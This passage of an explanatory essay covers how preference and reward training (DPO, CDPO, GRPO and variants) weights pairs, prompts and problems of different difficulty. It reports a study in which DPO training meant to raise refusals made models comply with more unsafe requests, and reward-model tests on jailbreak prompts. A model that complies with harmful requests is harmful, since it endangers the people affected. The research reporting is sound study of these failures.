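If only winning matters, AlphaGo's slack moves in won positions do no harm. Silver and colleagues call winning the "correct goal", and under the rules of a match they're right. Wu observes that strong players of many strategy games also prefer simple options when winning and complicated ones when losing.

Rewarding only wins is a problem when the margin matters. A student who wants to learn the best endgame gets poor advice from a program rewarded equally for winning by two points and by twelve. The program's scores would also mislead anyone using them to judge its strength. A comment published by the Future of Life Institute during the Lee match suggested that games that looked close could hide a large difference in skill.

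Playing for points might help even a program rewarded only for winning. A contributor to *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a thread on a Go forum, proposed choosing the higher-scoring move whenever two moves had nearly the same estimated chance of winning, since a bigger lead could protect against the program's blind spots. A perfectly accurate estimate would already include this benefit, but AlphaGo's estimates had errors, as its 70% estimate at move 79 showed.

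KataGo's score term can outweigh a small difference in winning chance. With c at 0.4, ten points near the expected margin count as much as about six percentage points of winning chance, so KataGo could choose a move that wins less often in order to win by more. A student reviewing a game might welcome that trade, but it would also distort play in a match where only the result counts.

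## Direct preference optimization: effort across prompts and within each pair

For language models, it usually matters how much better one answer is than another, unlike in Go, where a program loses little by ignoring the margin because winning by more earns nothing extra. In one pair, the rejected answer may recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, while in another it may only have a spelling mistake, but the training data records only which answer was preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on such pairs, so the effect of the missing margins is fairly easy to trace.

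### The loss and its gradient

Like RLHF, DPO aims for a high reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward function r, the policy that does best on this goal has a known form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* takes as its starting point:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies them up for answers with high rewards. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up every possible answer, which is far too expensive, but rearranging the equation offers a way round it:

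r(x, y) = β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a reward function. The more training has raised an answer's probability, the higher its implied reward. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. That leaves a margin, m, and a loss that depends only on the probabilities from two models:

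m = β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ]

loss = −log sigmoid(m)

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The update that reduces this loss is

change in θ ∝ β × sigmoid(−m) × [ ∇_θ log π(y_w | x) − ∇_θ log π(y_l | x) ]

The part in brackets makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The factor sigmoid(−m) sets how hard the pair pushes, much as the advantage does in GRPO. It depends on how far the policy is from ranking the pair correctly. The last column below shows, for comparison, how much a small improvement would raise the chance of winning a contest with the same margin:

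| Margin m | Weight under DPO | Gain in a contest |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In a contest, the incentive to exert effort weakens as either contestant pulls ahead. Under DPO, a pair's training weight shrinks only when the policy already agrees with the annotator's ranking by a wide margin. The pairs on which the policy disagrees most with the annotator get the largest weights. This helps if the annotator was right, but it also gives almost full weight to the annotator's mistakes when the policy strongly disagrees with them. *Direct Preference Optimization* found that the model could degenerate without this weighting, so it is still useful overall.

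At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so m is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5, including the pairs with the dangerous dose and the spelling mistake. After that, each pair's weight changes with how well the policy has learned it, regardless of how much the pair matters.

The make-up of the data also affects how DPO allocates effort. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), the formula for what DPO fits counts each pair as many times as annotators compared it. Ten pairs about spelling therefore start out with ten times the total weight of one pair about medicine. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that existing methods typically use one β for all pairs, which treats every judgment as equally decisive, though a developer could in principle vary β from pair to pair.

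### Why comparisons can't settle trade-offs between prompts

None of this would matter if a model could give the best possible answer to every prompt, but its room to improve is limited.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, and Model B has better spelling and style on the other two. Model B wins two comparisons out of three, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in spelling and style is worth 0.2, Model A is far better.

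They prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose there are only two models to choose from. Model 1 gives a better answer to a medical question, Model 2 gives a better answer to a request for a poem, and the models are otherwise identical. One developer cares mostly about medicine and another cares mostly about poetry, but they agree on which medical answer and which poem are better, so they would label every pair the same way. An algorithm given only those labels must pick the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

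The arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect which policy is best. Whitfill and Slocum show that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't either, as long as the number is the same for every prompt. If the rewards for poems grow tenfold and those for medical answers don't, the best policy can change. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine these multipliers.

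Asking people to compare whole models could avoid the problem, since the developer who cares about medicine would choose Model 1. But this is slow, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest a person might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

The theorem shows that comparisons must sometimes lead to the wrong model, but not how often. To look for trade-offs in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that DPO was trading some prompts off against others, with no information about which mattered more. That's plausible, but some of the increases may have another cause. When an annotator has made an unusual choice, learning what most annotators prefer will also raise the loss on that pair.

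### Asking what an improvement is worth

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum collect a number along with each choice. They hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, and asked for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic. For some judgments, the annotators valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. To keep annotators who give larger values from counting for more, the researchers propose dividing each person's values by their standard deviation.

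Two examples illustrate the range. For a question about data structures, one answer listed several and the other consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The stated value of the better answer was 6.34. For a question about the nuclear family, both answers were accurate, but one was somewhat more formal and informative. That difference was valued at 0.13.

To train on these numbers, Whitfill and Slocum replace the DPO loss with

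loss = (m − w)²

where w is the stated payment and m is the same margin as before. They call the method Cardinal DPO, or CDPO. At the start m is 0, so the data structures pair pushes about 49 times as hard as the nuclear family pair, whereas under DPO the two would push equally. The push also ends once the margin reaches w. DPO keeps widening every margin, although more and more slowly.

On held-out pairs, CDPO's margins predicted the stated payments with 55.92% less squared error than DPO's. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the payments contain information DPO fails to recover from choices. The comparison favours CDPO, which is trained to reduce this error. DPO could rank the pairs correctly by importance and still score badly because its margins were too large or too small. The researchers reduced that problem by matching the spread of the payments to that of Bradley-Terry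 scores.

Whitfill and Slocum then ran three training experiments. In the first, a single parameter set the mix between two models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO leaned towards the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (the figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right in a tie). DPO's 83% suggests that comparisons alone are often good enough. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have made the result look stronger than it is.

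The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. CDPO learned from the exact difference between the scores of two answers, while DPO learned only from which score was higher. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model earned a 50% higher average reward when trained with CDPO than with DPO. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with a small score difference, and CDPO's advantage grew as the difference increased. But these numerical labels had no human noise, so the experiment shows what perfect cardinal feedback could achieve.

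The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the real CardinalPrefs data. Except for the last row, the figures below show how often the trained model's implied rewards put two held-out answers in the same order as the annotator:

| | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
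| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, an automated test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO ranked only slightly more pairs correctly than DPO. It did better on pairs that mattered more and 11 percentage points worse on style, as expected from a change in how effort is allocated. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

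These results are fairly fragile, however. Most of the accuracies are close to chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for them. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO's lead on all pairs grew to 15 points. With β at 0.25, both methods ranked only 34% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. CDPO had the higher payment-weighted score at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

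### Noise, cost and imaginary money

Researchers have mostly avoided asking people for numbers because they expect the numbers to be noisy. In a small check, Whitfill and Slocum found about 67% agreement between annotators, somewhat below the 73% OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's rankings. Noise can also distort a squared loss more, since one careless payment of 50 has more influence than dozens of careful payments of 1. The first experiment is the best evidence against this worry, because it used real annotators' noisy payments and they still helped.

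Naming a price seems to add only a little time to each judgment, about 6 to 10% according to the annotators, although nobody measured this carefully. Whitfill and Slocum argue that CDPO would be worth using even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many labels, because it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. That comparison comes from the simulation with perfect labels, so it probably overstates the saving.

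The annotators did not pay the prices they stated, so they may have stated more than they would really pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments were not very different. Their theory provides a better defence. If everyone doubles every price, the ranking of models stays the same, because the multiplier is the same for all prompts. Exaggeration is a problem when it varies by subject, for example if annotators overstate the value of health advice because a low price would sound callous.

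Using language models as annotators would be cheaper, but their judgments can be inconsistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single set of values can explain the dollar amounts that language models give in answer to different kinds of questions, and finds that it cannot.

### Can choices reveal strength of preference?

A defender of DPO could reply that comparisons do carry information about strength of preference, because the Bradley-Terry formula estimates the size of the gap between two answers from how often people choose each one. *ResponseRank* (2025) provides some empirical evidence for this, finding that reward models trained only on choices can learn a significant amount about how far apart answers are.

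This doesn't contradict Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, which assumes that the annotator always picks the answer they prefer, so there are no mistakes to learn from. Under Bradley-Terry, the mistakes reveal the gaps. For the same reason, cleaner data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that even unlimited, noiseless comparisons, collected while the model trains, can fail to produce an approximately optimal model.

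The defence therefore depends on whether people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum argue that they often don't, since people may reject an obvious spelling mistake as reliably as dangerous medical advice. Subtle medical errors might even look less important than spelling mistakes, because fewer annotators notice them.

Whitfill and Slocum also point out that the stated payments cluster more tightly around their centre, and have thinner tails, than the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry requires. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula assumes a logistic curve for the random element in judging one pair, and the payments come from thousands of different pairs.

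Annotators can also mark a preference as slight, clear or strong, which gives more information than a bare choice but less than a price. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits such grades with a statistical model for ordered categories and predicts held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum object that the steps on such a scale have no fixed size. A grade of 5 needn't be worth five times a grade of 1, so the grades can't show whether one large improvement outweighs five small ones.

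### When annotators disagree

So far the aim has been to satisfy one developer with consistent priorities. Most datasets combine judgments from many people, which creates a further problem even when each person's choices are known perfectly.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to such data, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average share of wins against the others. DPO fits the same formula, so the result is also relevant to DPO.

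Suppose three out of five annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B has the highest Borda count:

| | Average share of comparisons won | If the three A supporters rank B last |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

B gains because the annotators also compared C, a weak answer that everyone ranks below B. If they had compared only A and B, A would have won. The last column shows why Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport. A's supporters can get A chosen by falsely ranking B below C.

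More fundamentally, Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where most users have high incomes and find information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poorer students, slightly annoying. If the information has a utility of −1 for 80% of users and 50 for the other 20%, its average utility is 9.2, but it still loses 80% of its comparisons, so training would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

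In effect, Borda count replaces the value a person places on an answer with the share of other answers that the person likes less, so very strong feelings count for little more than fairly strong ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be an advantage, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also point out that the Borda ranking normally matches the ranking by average value if personal tastes vary in the same way for every answer.

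Combining judgments made under two different instructions has the same effect, even if people don't disagree. Anthropic had annotators judge some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both sets did so 25.1% of the time. The researchers also trained a version that gives each answer a range of possible scores. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the rate fell to 13.4% for one variant, but its accuracy on helpfulness dropped by two percentage points.

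*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value a method can lose by learning from comparisons. It divides the average value of the best possible policy by the average value of the policy that training produces, and calls the worst case of this ratio the distortion. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 3 means that users might get a third of the value they could have had. In the paper's model, each user assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses answer A over answer B with probability sigmoid(s × (value of A − value of B)), where s measures how decisive users are.

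They prove that, if each user judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.5 when s is 5. A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. With s at 5, the minority chooses A over another answer 99% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time. Overall, A wins half its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so the data contains nothing that would distinguish A. Yet A is worth 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08.

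RLHF and DPO, which have the same distortion in this analysis, have a worse guarantee. If the policy is unconstrained, their distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most the square of the bound above. If a KL limit restricts the policy, their distortion can grow exponentially with s.

This happens because the fit weights each pair by how often annotators compared it. Suppose they nearly always compared answers A and B with a popular third answer, C, and hardly ever with each other. The fitted scores will then be accurate for comparisons with C but may put A and B in the wrong order. If the reference model almost never produces C, the KL limit restricts the policy mainly to A and B, the pair whose relative scores are least reliable.

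Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that does not fit scores. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit can beat in more than half of comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. These results all concern worst cases, though, and DPO may do much better on ordinary data. The exponential result also requires the compared answers to be very different from those the reference model would write. *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends sampling the pairs from the reference model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave the upper limit open for that case.

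### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO also allocates effort within each pair. It can widen the margin by making the preferred answer more likely or the rejected one less likely, and the loss depends only on the difference. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 40%, and β is 1:

| | Before training | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 40% | 90% | 20% |
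| Rejected answer | 40% | 9% | 2% |
| All other answers | 20% | 1% | 78% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In both outcomes, the preferred answer ends up ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the second outcome, the model gives the preferred answer half as often as before, and more than three quarters of its answers are ones nobody evaluated for this prompt.

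Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log probability of the preferred answers. Displacement occurs because the answers share parameters. If a model could adjust each answer separately, a DPO update would always make the preferred answer more likely.

For example, suppose a model chooses between "Yes", "No" and "Never" using a single internal number. Raising that number by 1 adds 1 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training has to raise the number. If the probabilities start at 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", an increase of 2 lowers "No" to 24% and "Never" to 0.4%, and raises "Yes" to 76%. "No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 63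 times as likely, so the loss has gone down, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues observed much the same thing in real models. They trained models on one statement at a time, which the model had to agree or disagree with in one word. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point and "Yes" became much more likely. This happened with a single training example and one-word answers, although earlier researchers had attributed such drops to limited capacity or the interaction of many training examples.

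Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following training, where DPO has worked well.

More worryingly, DPO can reduce refusals of unsafe requests even when it is meant to increase them. Razin and colleagues had two models write two answers to each unsafe request, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained each model on its own pairs. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

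In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model had picked the better one. The choice between two refusals hardly matters, but DPO starts these pairs at the same weight as a pair in which one answer refuses and the other helps with a crime. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of similar refusals, including the preferred one, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

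To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues devised a similarity score:

CHES = h_w · h_l − h_w · h_w

Here h_w is the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes as it reads the preferred answer, and h_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. On a standard preference dataset, training on higher-scoring groups of pairs caused larger drops in the preferred answers' probability, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. The number of words or letters that differed between the two answers didn't predict the drops. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate.

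An earlier remedy, DPO-Positive, changed the loss instead of the data. Pal and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and used it to train the Smaug series of models. It adds a term that favours keeping the preferred answer likely, so the second outcome in the table would have a higher loss than the first. They suspected that pairs with nearly identical wording caused the problem. Razin and colleagues tested a related change, adding ordinary imitation of the preferred answers to the DPO loss. They found that it prevented the fall in refusals but increased them less than filtering the data did.

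More recent work has mostly sorted displacement into types and looked for losses that resist it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes three patterns: both answers in a pair can become less likely, probability can concentrate on outputs the model was already confident about, and answers that were already unlikely can become drastically less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model, and *ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement in models that handle both images and text. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue, and proposes using ambiguous pairs to judge small trial changes to the model instead of optimising their margins directly.

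### How far this resembles sabotage

In DPO, lowering the rejected answer's log probability by 1 widens the margin as much as raising the preferred answer's by 1. Sabotage helps a worker in a contest for the same reason, since reducing a rival's output also widens the worker's lead.

When answers are short, most of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers has to come from lowering the rejected answer's probability. With β at 0.1, a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 when the chosen answer's log probability has risen by 20 relative to the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer is one word that starts at 40%, its log probability can rise by at most 0.92, because its probability can't exceed 100%. The rejected answer's log probability can keep falling without limit. Long answers start with much lower probabilities, so they have far more room to rise.

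Employers don't want workers to sabotage each other, but DPO is partly meant to make the rejected answer less likely. It also leaves the quality of the rejected text unchanged and only makes the model produce it less often. With likelihood displacement, the preferred answer becomes less likely too, and probability shifts to answers outside the pair.

The annotators who rank B below C are a much closer match. Like the students in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment who undercounted each other's envelopes, these annotators misreport a rival's quality on purpose, and they get the result they wanted.

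## Right-or-wrong rewards in GRPO: effort across easy and hard problems

DPO changes the weight of each pair as the policy learns to rank it. Similarly, GRPO weights each problem differently depending on how often the policy already solves it. This is clearest with the right-or-wrong rewards common in mathematics, where a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

### Advantages on easy and hard problems

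Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the group is so large that almost exactly that share of its answers is right. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation is sqrt(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

right answer: (1 − p) / sqrt(p(1 − p)) = sqrt((1 − p) / p)

wrong answer: −p / sqrt(p(1 − p)) = −sqrt(p / (1 − p))

If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, each right answer gets an advantage of about 4.4 and each wrong one about −0.23. But right answers are rare, so their large advantages don't mean the problem as a whole gets a lot of training.

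To compare whole problems, it helps to look at the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)). When the log-odds rise slightly, the log probability of a right answer rises at the rate 1 − p, and that of a wrong answer falls at the rate p. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1 − p and −p. Multiplying each advantage by its rate and averaging over right and wrong answers gives the pressure on the log-odds:

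p × (1 − p) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) × (−p) = p(1 − p)

Dividing the advantages by sqrt(p(1 − p)) changes this to sqrt(p(1 − p)). The last two columns below show the pressure as a share of what a problem with a 50% success rate gets:

| Success rate | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Pressure without division | Pressure with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
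| 5% | 4.36 | −0.23 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 2.00 | −0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.23 | −4.36 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Problems the model solves about half the time get the most pressure, with or without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division, the pressure follows the same curve as the gain from a small improvement in a contest, which is largest when the two sides are evenly matched. The division flattens the curve, so a problem the model solves 5% of the time gets 0.44 times the pressure of one it solves half the time, instead of 0.19 times. These formulas treat each problem separately, but in a real model a change made for one problem also affects the others.

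They also assume large groups. In a group of eight with one right answer, that answer's advantage is 2.65, however rare right answers are. With eight samples per problem, the problem with a 5% success rate gets only about 0.25 times as much pressure as a middling one, even after dividing by the standard deviation. With the 64 samples that DeepSeek used, it gets about 0.42 times as much. With two samples it gets 0.19 times as much, because the standard deviation is 0.5 whenever the two rewards differ, so the division scales every problem by the same factor.

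### What GRPO maximises

Without the division, the update raises the average success rate, and a percentage point counts equally on every problem. With the division and large groups, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives a different objective for each problem:

2 × arcsin(sqrt(p))

By this measure, raising a success rate from 5% to 10% is worth about 1.9 times as much as raising one from 50% to 55%. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives the version for finite groups, which also always increases with p. With only one problem, the rescaling wouldn't change which policy is best. It matters when raising the success rate on one problem lowers it on another, much as Whitfill and Slocum found with the unknown multipliers in pairwise data.

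Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, study where training converges when GRPO keeps its KL penalty. They show that with groups of two samples, the advantages depend only on which reward is higher, so GRPO turns scalar rewards into a pairwise signal. Its reward term then matches the one in Nash learning from human feedback, apart from constants. With very large groups, the reward term is the expected reward divided by the standard deviation. Without the division, it becomes the expected reward that RLHF uses.

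Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards also weakens the KL penalty where the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Vojnovic and Yun show that, in large groups, the division works like multiplying the penalty's coefficient β by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.22 at 5%.

For a question with only two possible answers, they calculate that the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1 − β with groups of two, and at least 1 / (1 + β²) with very large groups. At β = 0.04, a default in Hugging Face's training library, these minimums are 96% and 99.8%. The minimums hold however unlikely the better answer was at the start, as long as it was possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's success rate settles above the reference model's.

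These results describe where training would end up, not how long it would take. The endpoint is nearly the same for a problem the policy solves once in 10,000 attempts as for one it solves half the time, but eight sampled attempts at the harder problem almost never include a right answer to learn from.

### Groups with no signal

If every answer in a group is right, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if every answer is wrong. With N samples, the chance of such a group is

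p^N + (1 − p)^N

If the model has a p = 0.05 chance of answering a problem correctly and samples N = 8 answers per group, about 66% of groups will have answers that are all right or all wrong, and nearly all of those groups will be all wrong. At p = 0.5, the share is under 1%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, calculate how many samples it takes on average to get at least one right and one wrong answer:

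1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, a developer needs an average of 3 samples to get both a right and a wrong answer at p = 0.5, about 20 at p = 0.05 and about 100 at p = 0.01. For a 90% chance of getting both in one group at p = 0.01, the group would need about 230 samples.

In one run, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,900 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. Early on, all eight answers were wrong in up to about 95% of the groups. At every stage, fewer than 60% of the answers contributed to an update. By the 1,000th step, when many problems had become easy and others remained unsolved, only about 20% did.

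Without the division, the average pressure p(1 − p) already accounts for these empty groups. A hard problem gets its pressure only from the occasional group that isn't empty, and the computation spent on the others is wasted.

Mixed groups also slightly misrepresent how hard a problem is. When a group of eight answers to the 5% problem is mixed, about 15% of them are right on average, so a right answer looks less rare than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that mixed groups of two to eight samples tend to understate advantages on hard problems and overstate them on easy ones.

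### Dropping the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard the extra weight on very easy and very hard problems as a bias. Their method, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 100 tokens. This favours long wrong answers and short right ones. Dr. GRPO instead divides each answer's total loss by the same constant. Liu and colleagues found a similar length bias in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's own formula doesn't have it.

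A small Qwen model trained on competition mathematics with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than one trained with GRPO, at similar accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting by difficulty. The shorter answers probably come from removing the division by length.

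Other work suggests that the length bias may be small in GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within each GRPO step, and that the bias matters more in a related method, GSPO. In a check on 100 grade-school problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that early GRPO training lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at about 212.

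### Resampling uninformative groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division but discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. It then samples more problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes, to clipping and the treatment of long answers, raised the score to 42%, and adding the resampling last raised it to 50%.

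Eight points is a large gain, but the test has only 30 problems, and resampling might have added more or less if the researchers had introduced it earlier. The extra sampling also requires more computation, although *DAPO* reports reaching the same performance faster with it. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no gain in accuracy from the technique, but it describes removing individual answers from a group rather than removing whole groups, so its result may not apply to DAPO.

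Plain GRPO already biases training towards a narrow band of problems of middling difficulty, because groups whose answers are all right or all wrong don't change the model. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes this bias to DAPO, which discards those groups and replaces them with mixed ones. DAPO doesn't make a hard problem more likely to produce a mixed group, however. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of samples per problem so that hard problems also produce some signal.

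Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COPO*, object that discarding groups is especially wasteful for small models, for which most groups can be entirely wrong. They add an advantage that is the same for every answer to a problem, based on how the problem's average reward compares with the batch's average. A group of wrong answers then gets a negative advantage instead of none, which pushes the policy away from those answers without providing a right one. In a mixed group, the shared advantage can reward wrong answers along with right ones, so Han and colleagues rely on it mainly when the answers in a group agree.

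### Moving samples to harder problems

Li and colleagues keep the total number of samples fixed and divide it unevenly. They value N samples on a problem at

(1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N) × p(1 − p)²

The first part is the chance of a mixed group. The second is a rough estimate of how much one update would raise the success rate, and it peaks at p = 1/3. A problem with a 35% success rate has about the same value with 4 samples as a problem with a 19% success rate has with 16. The program estimates p from the previous pass through the data and chooses the allocation with the highest total value, treating the choice as a knapsack problem. Problems that the policy has never solved get whatever samples are left over.

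This let the program use up to 93 samples on a single problem while keeping the average at eight. The share of samples that contributed to updates rose by 20 to 40%. For three of the four models, the average score on six tests was 3.8, 1.9 and 2.3 points higher than with GRPO. The published averages show a gain of 2.7 points for the fourth, but its individual test scores imply only about 0.6. The method helped most when samples were scarce. With an average of four per problem, it raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score from 39.8 to 45.5.

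Easier problems also benefited. By the end of training, there were 3,596 problems this model never solved, compared with 3,793 under GRPO, and 9,274 it always solved, compared with 8,676. Much of the gain apparently came from greater reliability on problems the model could already solve sometimes.

### Maximising the logarithm of success

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the objective instead, maximising the average of log p rather than of p. As *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this gives each problem an extra weight of 1/p, so the pressure on the log-odds becomes 1 − p. A problem at 5% then gets 1.9 times as much pressure as one at 50%, and raising a success rate from 5% to 10% increases the objective about seven times as much as raising one from 50% to 55%.

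*ANCORA* (2026) implements the idea by dividing the advantages by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In a group of eight with one right answer, that answer gets an advantage of 7 and each wrong one gets −1. But two thirds of the groups on the 5% problem still contain no right answer. So with eight samples, the pressure on that problem is only about 0.6 times the pressure on a middling one, whereas the objective implies 1.9 times.

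*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) takes a similar approach, starting from DAPO and increasing the advantages of rare right answers on hard problems. The change adds fewer than 30 lines of code.

It isn't yet clear how much the choice of weights matters in practice. In early runs that weren't a controlled comparison, *ANCORA* reported no large or consistent difference in final performance between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The evidence for increasing the number of mixed groups is stronger, since the DAPO and knapsack papers both reported gains from it.

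### Distortion or efficient curriculum?

Under GRPO, a model learns little from problems it always solves or problems far beyond its ability. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls GRPO a "natural curriculum" because the model learns most from problems at the edge of its ability. Some developers select such problems deliberately. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only problems with success rates between, for example, 20% and 80%.

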